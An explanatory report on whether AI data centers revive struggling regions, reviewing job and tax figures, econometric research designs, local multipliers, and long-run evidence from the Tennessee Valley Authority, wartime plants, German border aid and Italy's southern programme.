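# Do AI data centers revive struggling regions? What the evidence on place-based policy shows

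## Data centers, struggling regions and place-based policy

A data center is a building or campus that houses servers and their power and cooling equipment. An AI data center trains AI models or runs them for users. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars, and the governments that compete for them tell residents to expect jobs, tax revenue and new industry. These promises appeal most in struggling regions, meaning areas where employment, income or population growth has stayed low for years compared with the rest of the country. Governments have tried to lift such regions since at least the 1930s with dams, tax zones and subsidized factories, and economists have had decades to measure the results. Data centers are part of that history, but they are unusual in employing very few people.

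### What an AI data center is

The industry measures a data center's size by its power capacity, the most electricity it can draw at any moment, in megawatts (MW). A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. The average American data center that opened between 2010 and 2023 had a capacity of 21 MW. Using company announcements and permits, Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber calculate in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (2026) that the average is around 100 MW for those opening or due to open between 2024 and 2030.

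Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks data center construction through satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic–Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment alone. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 MW at a site in Wisconsin by 2028. The data center figures are capacities, and actual use is lower.

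Building a data center with a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of server power costs about $44 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). About $30 billion of that buys computing hardware, and the other $14 billion covers costs such as the building shell, electrical equipment, construction labor and land. So when a company announces a $10 billion investment in a county, most of the money may go to chip and server makers elsewhere. The hardware also ages quickly, so a county that taxes it is taxing equipment the owner must keep replacing. Epoch AI's model of a typical 1 GW site puts the yearly cost at $8.5 billion, rising to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

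Data centers employ far more people during construction than in operation. Companies told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, and then has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. That is 30 construction workers for each permanent job, the top of the range of 12 to 30 that *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a Rockefeller Institute of Government brief, drew from earlier studies. Meta expects more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction in El Paso, Texas, and more than 300 afterwards, according to *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) in Newsweek. For a $10 billion project, 300 permanent jobs works out to roughly $33 million per job.

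Some promises are more generous, such as Amazon's announcement of 2,250 construction jobs and 750 full-time positions in northwest Louisiana. Such numbers often count different things. Meta's 4,000 is a peak headcount, whereas the 8,000 or more construction workers that Oracle (2026) reports for its site in Abilene, Texas, include everyone who has worked on the project so far. Estimates of the permanent workforce at Abilene run from 100 to 1,000, according to Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*.

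National job totals are even less reliable. Scott cites a federal estimate of over 500,000 data center employees in 2023, while the advocacy group Food & Water Watch estimates that as few as 23,000 people held a permanent data center job in 2024. The larger figure probably covers the whole data processing and hosting industry, including people who work in offices far from any data center. The smaller one is based on the assumption that every state employs as many people per megawatt as Virginia does. Official figures can also combine temporary and permanent jobs. JLARC's consultants estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia, which George Mason University (2026) splits into about 59,000 in temporary construction and 15,000 in permanent operations.

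The two main types of data center differ in ownership. A large cloud or AI company, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta, builds a hyperscale facility for its own computing. The owner of a colocation facility rents space to other companies, often twenty or more, which bring their own machines. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, found that the median American county that went on to host only hyperscale facilities had 36,000 private-sector jobs before its first large data center arrived. For colocation the median was 366,000. Colocation owners want to be near existing networks in big cities, while hyperscale companies want cheap land and power, so a remote county that gets a data center will most likely get a hyperscale one.

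AI adds another reason to build data centers far from cities. When a finished model answers users' requests, the time data takes to travel (latency) matters for many services, which favors sites near customers. Training, the long computation that produces the model, has no user waiting for a response. JLARC therefore thought that economically distressed localities, which had struggled to attract ordinary data centers, might be able to compete for training sites. The distinction is less clear in practice, since one campus can do both kinds of work.

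### The promise to host communities

Place-based policy is public spending, tax relief or regulation aimed at particular places rather than particular people. A government can invest directly in a region, as the United States began doing in the 1930s with the Tennessee Valley Authority, which built dams and power lines in a poor part of the South. It can also cut taxes for firms that hire within a designated poor district, as with the federal empowerment zones of the 1990s. States and counties also subsidize single companies to attract a particular factory, and they exempt whole industries from certain taxes. Bahar and Wright note that at least 35 states now have incentives written specifically for data centers. Kansas, for instance, waives sales tax on facilities that invest at least $250 million and create at least 20 jobs, a low job requirement for that much investment.

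Empowerment zones target places in need, whereas states usually offer data center tax exemptions to win an investment and leave the company to decide whether to build near a struggling area.

Companies make their case to residents mostly on jobs. Amazon told Newsweek that its data center investments supported more than 270,000 American jobs in 2025, including builders, technicians, and workers at suppliers and local businesses. Microsoft expects its planned site in Pecos, Texas, to create over 6,000 construction jobs, followed by "hundreds of long-term operational roles". Google's campus in Jackson County, Alabama, on the site of a former coal plant, is one of the industry's clearest images of revival. *The Local Costs of the AI Boom*, published by NCRC, a coalition of community-investment groups, describes the same hope that outside capital, demand for labor and tax revenue would revitalize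 the economies of rural and disadvantaged areas, then turns to the drawbacks.

"Revitalize" can mean many things, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as revitalization. Five tests cover most of what residents have been told to expect.

1. Residents' employment. More of the people who already live in the area have work. A rise in the number of jobs in the county is weaker evidence, because commuters and traveling construction crews may fill them.
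2. Wages. Local pay rises, and rises by more than rents and other living costs.
3. New firms outside the facility. Suppliers or unrelated businesses open or expand nearby, so that the area does not depend on one employer.
4. Public revenue after subsidies. The taxes a government actually collects exceed what it waives or spends to bring the project in and serve it.
5. Persistence. The gains last once the builders leave or the aid runs out.

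A county could easily pass the revenue test and fail the others, collecting more revenue with no increase in employment. The money would be worth having, especially if it went into schools or lower taxes, but it would not amount to the industrial comeback that the announcements suggest.

### Where companies build

Companies rule out most places on engineering grounds before anyone discusses tax breaks. Bahar and Wright list four requirements: high-capacity power, access to long-distance fiber-optic cable, land that allows heavy industrial use and, for water-cooled campuses, a large water supply. Power comes first, since a hyperscale campus needs 100 to 500 MW around the clock and a county without a high-voltage substation may wait years for one. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma 2026) reviews the literature on siting and also ranks power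 first, with fiber close behind.

Data centers are heavily clustered. Only 7.6 percent of American counties had one by 2020, according to *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026). Proposals have since spread much further. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) lists 2,156 proposed projects, including some that developers later cancelled, in 703 of the country's 3,222 counties. Nearly all the research on local effects is American, and so is most of the construction. North America had 64 percent of the planned power in giant projects proposed in the first half of 2026, down from 80 percent in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026).

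So far, most data centers have not been built in struggling places. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues matched 5,105 data center campuses, existing and planned, to census tracts, which are neighborhoods of a few thousand people. On average, the host tracts had higher incomes and less poverty than tracts without data centers. The researchers had expected the opposite, because unpopular land uses tend to end up in poorer tracts. Newer sites are moving to less dense areas, with 383 people per square kilometer in tracts with sites planned for 2026–2030, compared with 1,534 for sites that opened in 2010–2023. The income advantage also disappears by about 2029. However, many announced projects will never open, and a well-off tract can be in a declining region.

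In Virginia, the state with the most data centers, 80 percent of the industry is in three localities near Washington. JLARC found that some distressed areas, particularly in the southwest, lack both the power and the large flat sites that data centers need. But a town that has lost its power plant or steel mill may still have the transmission lines that served it, which may be why Google chose a coal site in Alabama. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues suspect, though, that small rural governments, with few planners and lawyers, are the least equipped to negotiate good terms.

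Host counties were also doing well before the data centers came. Bahar and Wright studied 93 counties that received their first large facility between 2008 and 2024. From 2003 to 2007, before any of them had one, private employment grew by 13.6 percent in these counties and by 7.8 percent in others. The future hosts also had higher wages and typically about eight times as many jobs. Simply comparing the two groups will therefore mistake growth that was already under way for an effect of data centers. Even an accurate estimate for these counties may not apply to struggling ones, which might gain more because they have idle workers to hire, or less because they have few firms able to supply the campus.

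### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Measuring a data center's effect on a county requires knowing what would have happened there without it. Researchers cannot observe this counterfactual, so they estimate it from other places. Most studies in this field use one of four research designs, which differ mainly in how they choose those places.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a host county with the change in a similar county without a data center. If the host county goes from 10,000 jobs to 10,800 while the other goes from 10,000 to 10,500, the estimated effect is 300 jobs. The method assumes that the two would otherwise have grown at the same pace, which is doubtful for data centers. Applied to Bahar and Wright's counties with 2003 as "before" and 2007 as "after", it gives an estimated effect of 5.8 percentage points of job growth, although no large data center had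 opened by then. Their own regression of this type, over the full period, gave a 15 percent gain in private employment, which they rejected as inflated.

Synthetic control improves on a single comparison county by using a weighted mixture of several that tracked the host closely for years before the data center opened. Suppose a host's employment used to move like 60 percent of county B plus 40 percent of county C. After the data center opens, the mixture grows by 5 percent and the host by 7, so the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. Bahar and Wright drew each mixture from the 200 counties closest in size that never hosted a large facility, and their estimate fell from 15 percent to about 4. Companies with good information may still pick counties that are about to grow quickly, which matching on past trends cannot reveal. The gap between the host and the mixture also exaggerates the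 gain if the host's new jobs came from a comparison county.

An instrumental variable is something that pushes data centers toward some counties and affects local jobs in no other way. Alvarez and colleagues used distance to old junctions of the long-distance fiber network, combined with the growth of data center revenue in China, which no American county could influence. Suppose that 10 in 100 counties near a junction get a data center, compared with 2 in 100 counties far from one, and that jobs grow 0.16 percent more on average in the near group. If the extra 8 in 100 account for the whole difference, each data center raised employment by 2 percent (0.16 divided by 0.08).

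An instrument is valid only if it affects local growth in no other way than through data centers, but good fiber may attract other employers too. Alvarez and colleagues also used each county's 1980 share of the country's college-educated urban population, and counties with many graduates had plenty of other reasons to grow. Bahar and Wright used a different instrument, the number of high-voltage substations a county already had, and tested it on industries that data centers should not affect. The instrument did not pass this test cleanly, so they used it only to check whether the effect of data centers was positive or negative.

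The last design compares chosen sites with sites that were nearly chosen. If a company short-lists two counties and builds in one, and employment then grows by 3 percent there and by 2 percent in the runner-up, the estimated effect is one percentage point. Greenstone and colleagues made this approach well known in 2010 with a study of large factories. Data center companies often hide their plans behind shell firms, which makes runners-up hard to identify, so researchers can use places with cancelled projects instead. In later results, which they summarized in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Bahar and Wright compared places where a data center was built with places where developers had announced one of 52 projects and then dropped it.

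Comparing places that got data centers with places where projects were cancelled directly addresses the siting problem, since both groups had what developers were looking for. But if a developer pulled out because the local economy was souring, the comparison makes data centers look better than they are, and if residents of a thriving suburb fought the project off, it makes them look worse. With only 52 cancelled projects, the year-by-year estimates are also noisy. Still, the choice of comparison can change the answer. A wage gain of about 3 percent in Bahar and Wright's earlier paper disappeared once they had both a larger sample and this comparison group.

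## Economic theory: how one investment could lift a region

If employment grows after a data center opens, it should be possible to trace how the money reached local people. Economists describe five routes. The owner pays its own staff, it buys from local suppliers, the staff spend their wages nearby, other firms may become more productive, and taxes on the site pay for public services. A data center uses an enormous amount of capital and very few workers, which weakens all of these routes except possibly taxes.

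A hypothetical county has 10,000 private-sector jobs, and a company builds a 100 MW data center there with 150 permanent workers. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the facility costs about $4.4 billion, or $29 million per permanent job.

### The five channels

**Payroll.** If the 150 workers earn $100,000 each, the payroll is $15 million a year. Epoch AI's cost model implies that a site of this size costs about $850 million a year to own and run, so payroll would be less than 2 percent of the total. At Scott's ratio of 12 to 30 builders per permanent job, construction would employ 1,800 to 4,500 people in a county with 10,000 jobs, but most would leave when the work ended.

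The county's total output would still jump, because output includes the return on the machines, which goes to the company's shareholders. In *The Economics of Place-Making Policies*, Glaeser and Gottlieb (2008) point to Sioux Falls, South Dakota, where output per person was far above income per person, and they presume that heavy physical capital explains the gap. A rise in a county's GDP is therefore poor evidence that its residents are better off.

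**Local suppliers.** The effect on local suppliers depends on how much an industry buys from other firms and how much of that it buys locally (Bartik and Sotherland, 2019, *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*). The computing hardware, about two thirds of the cost, comes from elsewhere, but local firms can compete for security, cleaning, repairs and some of the building work. Headcounts like JLARC's already include on-site contractors, so adding them again as supplier jobs would count them twice.

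**Workers' spending.** Data center staff spend part of their pay at local restaurants, clinics and garages, which then hire more people. High pay strengthens this effect, because richer households spend a larger share of their income on personal services. But the number of staff limits the total, and a technician who commutes from the next county does most of that spending there.

**Productivity spillovers.** Firms near other firms can draw on a larger pool of specialized workers and suppliers, and ideas spread as people meet or change employers. Both effects depend on people, and the data center employs 150, which raises the county's employment by 1.5 percent. Even if every 1 percent of extra employment made local firms 0.1 percent more productive, the gain would be 0.15 percent. New power lines and fiber could also help other firms if the data center leaves them some capacity. It may not,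 since it uses 100 MW, enough to supply ten small towns. Growth also offsets these gains by raising land prices, wages and other costs for existing firms, which Bartik and Sotherland call congestion. A data center competes for far more power, land and electricians than the size of its staff would suggest.

**Taxes.** Property tax depends on a site's value, so it can benefit a region even when the site employs few people. If the county taxes only the $1.4 billion not spent on computing hardware, at 1 percent a year, it collects $14 million annually. That is nearly as much as the facility's entire payroll and enough to employ 200 teachers, deputies and road workers at $70,000 each.

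However, competition between counties can return this money to the company. Kline and Moretti (2013), in *People, Places and Public Policy*, treat the contest for a new facility as an auction. If a data center is worth $100 million to one county and $80 million to the second-highest bidder, the first county can win by offering the company slightly more than $80 million, which leaves the county with a gain of less than $20 million. If the two counties value the data center equally, the company gets its full value to the winning county.

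### The local multiplier

The local multiplier is the number of further local jobs that follow from one new job in a business selling outside the area. Economists call such a business tradable. They usually estimate the multiplier on manufacturing, because, as the Cleveland Fed (2014) explains, it is hard to tell which services are tradable. A data center clearly is, since its customers can be anywhere. The formula is:

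further jobs per new tradable job = elasticity × (non-tradable jobs ÷ tradable jobs)

The elasticity is the percentage by which non-tradable employment grows when tradable employment grows by 1 percent. The best-known estimate comes from Enrico Moretti's *Local Multipliers* (2010), which used census data on American metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2000. Moretti predicted each city's factory job growth from the national growth of its industries, so that local events would not drive the result. He estimated an elasticity of 0.335. Multiplying that by the roughly 4.75 non-tradable jobs that existed for every tradable one gives about 1.59 new non-tradable jobs for each new tradable job. At that ratio, a city that adds 100 factory jobs can expect about 159 more jobs elsewhere in its economy.

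In the imaginary county, 150 direct jobs would lead to roughly 240 more. The total of 390 is 3.9 percent of private employment, which would be a good result for a place in decline. In a county with 36,000 private jobs, the median for places that went on to host only hyperscale facilities, the same 390 jobs would be 1.1 percent.

Other researchers' estimates vary, and many are lower. Van Dijk (2015), in *Local Multipliers in United States Cities*, used Moretti's files to reproduce the 1.59 exactly. The multiplier fell to 0.84 when van Dijk counted some services as tradable, changed how the calculation weighted the two decades, and left each city out of the national trend used to predict its own growth. But van Dijk's later published article, *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (2017), estimated it at 1.6 to 1.7. Osman and Kemeny (2022), in *Local job multipliers revisited*, corrected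 for other problems, including samples limited to more populous regions, and found half an additional job for each new one.

Bartik and Sotherland define the multiplier differently, as total jobs per initial job, including the initial one. Their range of 1.3 to 1.8 for local labor markets therefore means 0.3 to 0.8 further jobs per initial job. For single counties, their range of 0.9 to 1.2 means anything from a loss of 0.1 jobs to a gain of 0.2.

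| Estimate | Further jobs per direct job | Total new jobs in the imaginary county | Share of its 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti's 2010 paper, manufacturing | 1.6 | 390 | 3.9% |
| Moretti's 2010 paper, high-tech | 4.9 | 885 | 8.9% |
| Van Dijk, 2015 replication | 0.84 | 276 | 2.8% |
| Osman and Kemeny | 0.5 | 225 | 2.3% |
| Bartik and Sotherland, local labor markets | 0.3 to 0.8 | 195 to 270 | 2.0% to 2.7% |
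| Bartik and Sotherland, counties | −0.1 to 0.2 | 135 to 180 | 1.4% to 1.8% |

Impact studies written for incentive deals often start from input-output models, which trace purchases between industries. At the state level, these models commonly estimate 2.5 to 4 total jobs per initial job. They assume that wages and prices stay the same however much an area grows, so Bartik and Sotherland expect them to overstate the effect.

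There are several reasons to doubt that a factory multiplier applies to a data center in a struggling county. One is that Moretti's figure uses the average ratio of non-tradable to tradable jobs in cities, and a rural county that depends on farming or a few plants will have a lower ratio. In a county with 3,000 tradable jobs and 7,000 others, the same elasticity gives 0.78 additional jobs per new tradable job instead of 1.59. Another is that rural residents do more of their shopping in other counties.

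The multiplier also depends on people being able to move in and take the new jobs, since otherwise employers bid up wages. *Local Multipliers, Mobility, and Agglomeration Economies* finds that in Japan the effect disappears where labor mobility is low. *Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden* (Moretti and Thulin 2012) finds a multiplier of about 0.5 for Sweden, where people move less and unemployment benefits are more generous than in the United States.

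The high-tech multiplier of 4.9 may not apply to data centers in struggling regions, even if data centers count as high-tech. Moretti and Thulin attribute that number to high wages and strong agglomeration economies. Bartik and Sotherland found large high-tech multipliers, close to 3 in total jobs, only in places that already had a high-tech cluster. Multipliers were modest in places with well below average high-tech concentration, which presumably include most struggling counties.

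A data center could also have a higher jobs multiplier than a factory because of the taxes it pays. In the earlier example, the 200 public employees alone would add 1.3 jobs per direct job. If researchers find a high multiplier for data centers, it may therefore reflect a county spending its tax revenue rather than any new industry, and a tax abatement would remove most of that effect.

These estimates don't show who gets the jobs. *Local Multipliers, Unemployment and Migration* estimates the US multiplier at 1.02, and higher where unemployment is high. Workers from other regions filled most of the additional jobs, and there was no significant multiplier for people who already lived in the city.

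### Wages, rents and who gains

Newcomers need housing, and their demand for it can shift the gains from workers to property owners. The standard account, spatial equilibrium, goes back to papers by Sherwin Rosen (1979) and Jennifer Roback (1982). It assumes that people move until no one can do better by moving again. If one town pays $5,000 a year more than another and is equally pleasant, people will move there and bid up rents until living there costs $5,000 more.

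There is fairly good evidence that higher housing costs cancel out higher local incomes in the long run. Glaeser and Gottlieb found that house prices across American metropolitan areas rise by nearly $10 for each extra dollar of income per person. If owning a house costs about 10 percent of its price each year in interest, tax and upkeep, each extra dollar of income comes with nearly a dollar of extra housing costs.

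Not everyone is willing to move, though, and towns can build houses. Kline and Moretti's model allows for both. In the model, workers in a place too small to affect housing costs elsewhere keep A ÷ (A + B) of any rise in wages, and property owners get the rest. A is the extra yearly income, after rent, that would attract 1 percent more residents, and B is the increase in yearly rent when the population grows by 1 percent. If A is $100, workers keep 56 percent in a town with little room to build, where B is $80, and 83 percent in a town with many empty houses, where B is $20. If everyone would move for the smallest gain, A is zero and workers keep nothing.

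Struggling regions often resemble the second town, since their housing was built when more people lived there. A data center also attracts few permanent residents, so any lasting wage gain, and the rise in rents it would cause, should be small. Construction crews can push rents up more while they are in town. The owner of a large, flat site near a substation is the most certain to gain, because the company needs that particular land. The many residents who own their homes would also gain from rising prices, but renters would not.

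In the same model, a subsidy is most efficient when it raises local earnings without attracting anyone, because people who move to collect it are barely better off but still cost taxpayers money. With full employment, a subsidy can add jobs in one place only by drawing workers from another, so the most efficient place-based subsidy creates no jobs at all. Kline and Moretti call this "somewhat ironic" and then drop the assumption of full employment.

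### When local gains add up to a national one

A firm can make its neighbors more productive, but these spillovers are not necessarily a net gain. If the firm would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the neighbors it would have had there lose the same benefit.

Suppose that productivity rises by 0.2 percent whenever employment per square mile rises by 1 percent, and that workers everywhere produce about the same amount. If 100 workers move from a city of 100,000 workers to a county of 10,000, the county's employment grows by 1 percent. Its 10,000 workers each produce 0.2 percent more, which adds up to the output of 20 workers. The city's employment shrinks by 0.1 percent, and its 100,000 workers each produce 0.02 percent less, which also adds up to the output of 20 workers. The gain and loss cancel because the county's percentage change is larger but applies to fewer workers. This happens whenever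 a 1 percent change in density changes productivity by the same percentage in both places.

Kline and Moretti estimated this elasticity for American manufacturing from 1970 to 2000 and found it nearly constant. They caution that they might have missed mild variation and that other industries or periods could differ. Glaeser and Gottlieb, using differences in climate to explain why some cities grew, found little sign that spillovers are larger in small cities. Neither pair studied data centers, but anyone who claims a national gain from steering data centers to poor counties has to explain why the spillovers would be larger there.

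One investment might lift a region by pushing it past a threshold. *Estimating the Impacts of Spatially-Biased Policies* (Gregory 2025) lists this "big push" among the reasons governments give for zone policies. A region may be stuck because its labor market is too thin to attract employers, who would come if others came first. In that case, a large temporary subsidy could have permanent effects. The evidence for such thresholds is mixed. After the atomic bombs, the populations of Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier trends fairly quickly. This suggests that places have a natural size, but it would also happen if everyone expected the cities to recover and acted accordingly. Even if thresholds exist, a data center with 150 jobs would provide only a weak push.

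Spillovers may also reach other regions. Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues (2024) found that large new industrial plants raised productivity at nearby plants and, through firms that operate in several regions, at distant ones. This makes a national gain more plausible, since the benefits need not come at another region's expense. But a plant's location matters less the further its benefits spread.

Two other conditions have better support in theory. One is that the government provides something useful that private firms would not have built, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did. The other is that the investment employs people who would otherwise be out of work, so the new jobs are not simply taken from somewhere else. Kline and Moretti show that when hiring is costly, firms may advertise too few jobs, especially in less productive places. A hiring subsidy aimed at those places can then raise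 national output, even if workers are free to move.

### Helping places or helping people

The long dispute over whether governments should aid poor places or poor people centers on the value of putting idle people to work. Glaeser and Gottlieb favor aiding people. They argue that low housing costs already partly compensate residents of poor areas, and that aid to those areas raises property prices and encourages people to stay where they produce less. In 2004, output per person was about $74,000 in Bridgeport, Connecticut, and $16,000 in Brownsville, Texas. Glaeser and Gottlieb would rather help people move from Brownsville to Bridgeport than try to turn Brownsville into a financial center. Such moves would require productive areas to loosen the land-use rules that keep newcomers out.

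Ten years later Edward Glaeser co-wrote the best-known argument for place-based policy, *Jobs for the Heartland*. Austin, Glaeser and Summers (2018) observed that Americans had largely stopped moving to places with more opportunity. At least 6 percent moved to another county each year between 1950 and 1992, but no more than 3.9 percent had done so in any year since 2008. Since 1978, real house prices had risen by 200 percent in Boston and 300 percent in San Francisco, while Detroit's had hardly changed. The people who did leave were better educated than those who stayed. Joblessness had also become persistent in particular places. In 2016 more than 35 percent of men aged 25 to 54 in Flint, Michigan, were not working, compared with 5 percent in Alexandria, Virginia.

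Their main argument is that job growth reduces joblessness more where more people are out of work. They measured how much joblessness falls when a place's industries grow nationally, and found that the effect was almost 50 percent larger where the share of men not working was 10 points higher. If the pattern holds at the extremes, the same growth in labor demand would reduce joblessness about twice as much in Flint as in Alexandria. They also estimate that each person out of work costs others, through lost taxes, benefits and strain on families, between 0.21 and 0.36 of a low-paid worker's wage. Hiring a jobless person into a $30,000 job would therefore save others $6,300 to $10,800 a year, in addition to what the worker gains. Darling (2024), in *Evaluating Economic Policies with Geographic MVPFs*, similarly argues that a jobs program may achieve more per dollar where employment is persistently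 low.

Austin and colleagues concede that the state a person lives in explains only 1.1 percent of the variation in income, so aid to poor states misses most poor people and reaches many who are not poor. They call their own results "far from definitive", and when they repeated the test with military spending, most of the differences between places were too imprecise to rely on. A large rise in total employment may also do little for the men in Flint if people from other regions take most of the additional jobs.

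This is why the design of the aid matters. Austin and colleagues favor subsidies to employment, such as a larger tax credit for low-paid workers in places where few people work. A data center exemption subsidizes capital instead, which raises demand for labor less per dollar, as Kline and Moretti note. In the imaginary county, waiving a 6 percent sales tax on $3 billion of computing hardware would cost $180 million, or about $460,000 for each of the 390 jobs in the Moretti scenario. The same sum would pay $10,000 a year toward the wages of 1,800 workers for ten years. But this comparison assumes the company would have built there without the exemption. Otherwise, the state would never have collected the $180 million and could not spend it on wages.

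## Long-run evaluations of public investment programmes

Advocates of large investments in struggling regions say temporary spending should leave a region stronger after the money stops. Otherwise, the subsidy has only redistributed money. Economists can test for lasting benefits only in programs that ended long ago, including several that began between the 1930s and the 1970s.

These programs are the best evidence on what makes a local gain last, although none of them built data centers and they ran in economies with far more factory work than today's.

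### Factory jobs that outlasted the subsidy

Between 1934 and 2000 the federal government spent about $20 billion (in 2000 dollars) on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), nearly three quarters of it from 1940 to 1958. The money paid for dams, a 650-mile navigation canal, roads, schools and flood control across 163 of the country's poorest counties. In the early 1950s the subsidy was worth about $750 a year to a typical household, a tenth of its income. In 1959 Congress made the power system pay for itself, and federal transfers fell to almost nothing.

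President Roosevelt meant the TVA to be the first of several such authorities. A 1937 Senate bill proposed seven more, but it failed after the administration split over their powers. Ten similar bills failed in 1945. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compares the TVA counties with the 828 counties that six of the proposed authorities would probably have covered, and also with the rest of the South and the rest of the country. The first comparison is a good version of the nearly-chosen-site design, because political disputes in Washington had little to do with each county's growth prospects. The bills did not list counties, so Kline and Moretti had to reconstruct the boundaries. After adjusting for conditions in 1920 and 1930, they found no significant difference in growth between the TVA counties and any of the three groups from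 1900 to 1940.

From 1940 to 1960, farm employment in the TVA counties grew 11.9 percentage points per decade faster than in the proposed authorities, and manufacturing employment grew 9.7 points faster. Farming lost its gains from 1960 to 2000, when its employment grew 13 to 16 points per decade more slowly than in the comparison groups. But manufacturing employment kept growing faster, by about 3 points per decade, for forty years after the federal money ended. Kline and Moretti think this is probably because factories make nearby businesses more productive and farms do not.

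The region's lead in manufacturing lasted forty years, but it may not be permanent. In Kline and Moretti's model, it slowly shrinks as the dams and roads wear out. In practice, local taxpayers and electricity customers paid to maintain them after 1959, so the region never had to manage without them.

Manufacturing wages and house prices barely changed in the Tennessee Valley. Family incomes seem to have risen, because people moved from farm work into better-paid factory work. Kline and Moretti put the Tennessee Valley Authority's national benefits at $23.8 billion and its costs at $17.3 billion. They attribute the whole surplus to infrastructure that made firms more productive, because they estimate that the gains from clustering were offset by equal losses elsewhere.

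American wartime factories are a second case, with better evidence on who gained. During the Second World War, the military wanted new plants away from the big industrial cities for security. Companies did not want to own large factories in scattered places, so the government paid for them. The choice of site often depended on luck. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan was built on land from a charitable farm camp that Henry Ford had set up. General Motors later bought the plant and ran it until 2010.

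*The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) compares 90 counties that received at least $10 million of these plants (about $150 million in 2020 dollars) with about 1,400 that did not, leaving out the 100 largest manufacturing counties. Among counties of similar population, the two groups looked alike before the war. By 1970 the counties with plants had 30 percent more manufacturing employment, 20 percent more people, and family incomes 7 to 8 percent higher. The number of manufacturing businesses hardly rose at first, so the early gain probably came from the new plants themselves.

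Garin and Rothbaum then used birth and tax records to follow people who were children in these counties before the war, wherever they later lived. As adults, the men earned about $1,200 a year more in 2020 dollars (2.5 percent) than men from the comparison counties. The gain was about $1,800 for men from the poorest families and zero for men from the richest. Women's own earnings did not rise. More schooling explains little of the effect. Most of the men who gained had stayed and found better-paid factory work.

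This is unusually direct evidence that an investment helped existing residents and not just newcomers. But the plants needed many semi-skilled workers, strong unions bargained for their pay, and American industry had few foreign competitors. Garin and Rothbaum warn that a highly automated plant today may not have the same effect.

They also found no detectable effect from plants that cost between $1 million and $10 million. The 100 MW facility in the hypothetical county costs $4.4 billion, about 30 times the $10 million threshold in today's money. But bigger wartime plants also employed many more people, whereas this facility has 150 jobs, so its cost alone doesn't suggest that it would have a similar effect.

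### Public works and the local tax base

West Germany's aid to its eastern border shows that gains can last without any change in workers' skills. The Iron Curtain had cut the border districts off from nearby markets, and the government feared that people would leave. From 1971 it offered firms there investment grants of up to 25 percent. With tax deductions, the aid could cover about half the cost of an initial investment. The program also paid for roads, housing, day care centers and other public works. It wound down by 1994, after the government redirected the money to East Germany following reunification.

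A district qualified for the aid if at least half of its land or population was within 40 kilometers of the border. This rule allows a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just on either side of a cutoff. Districts near the cutoff were otherwise much alike, but only those that met it got the aid. Von Ehrlich and Seidel (2016), in *The persistent effects of place-based policy*, used both this rule and the boundary of the aided zone. They estimated that the aid had raised income per square kilometer by 30 to 50 percent by 1986. In 2010, sixteen years after the program ended, the gap was no smaller.

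However, a substantial part of the gap came from businesses and people relocating across the line, which makes the gain look larger than it is. Land rents also rose by about 30 percent, roughly enough to cancel the gain in income per person. The main winners were people who had owned land there before 1971. In the Tennessee Valley, where land was plentiful and building rules were loose, property prices had hardly changed.

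In the published version, von Ehrlich and Seidel (2018) trace the persistence to public investment. More economic activity gave local governments a larger tax base, which let them keep spending on infrastructure after the aid ended. Workforce education did not change.

This is the most encouraging result for a county that hosts a data center, because the effect depends on tax revenue and not on a large payroll. The hypothetical county's $14 million a year in property tax would come to about $470 per person if it had 30,000 residents. The German aid was worth roughly €194 to €373 per person per year in the 1980s, at 2010 prices, so the amounts are of a similar order of magnitude. But the German tax base was spread over many firms and households, while a data center is a single taxpayer that can close, and its owner may have negotiated an exemption before it arrived. To get a similar effect,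 the county would also have to spend the money on things that other employers need.

### The same money in weaker places

Italy is a rare case in which similar aid went to two kinds of place. From 1950 to 1992 the government ran a huge development program for the South, first building infrastructure and then subsidizing factories as well. In the 1960s it chose 14 industrial areas, each around a large city, and gave them more generous grants and their own public works. The extra help ended in the late 1970s.

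By law, each industrial area had to include every municipality bordering its central city. Municipalities slightly further out could be included or left out. In *Place-Based Industrial Policies and Local Development in the Long Run*, Incoronato and Lattanzio (2026) compared the two groups, which had been similar in 1951. By 1991, the bordering municipalities had 43 more workers per square kilometer. By 2011 the gap was 63, as large as the average density of municipalities near the boundary between the two groups.

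Manufacturing received nearly all the government grants, but its employment levelled off when the extra help ended and then slowly declined, while service employment kept growing. At first the growth was in shops, restaurants and similar businesses, with about 0.95 additional service jobs for each factory job. From the 1980s, fields such as computing, finance and consulting also grew, and by 2011 they made up almost half of the gain in services.

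In 2011 wages were still about 10 percent higher in the industrial areas, and the share of residents who had finished high school was 10 percentage points higher. Incoronato and Lattanzio point to the type of factory as an explanation. The industrial areas ended up with more high-technology manufacturing, and these factories trained skilled workers and bought business services. Service firms near the central cities increasingly hired people from them.

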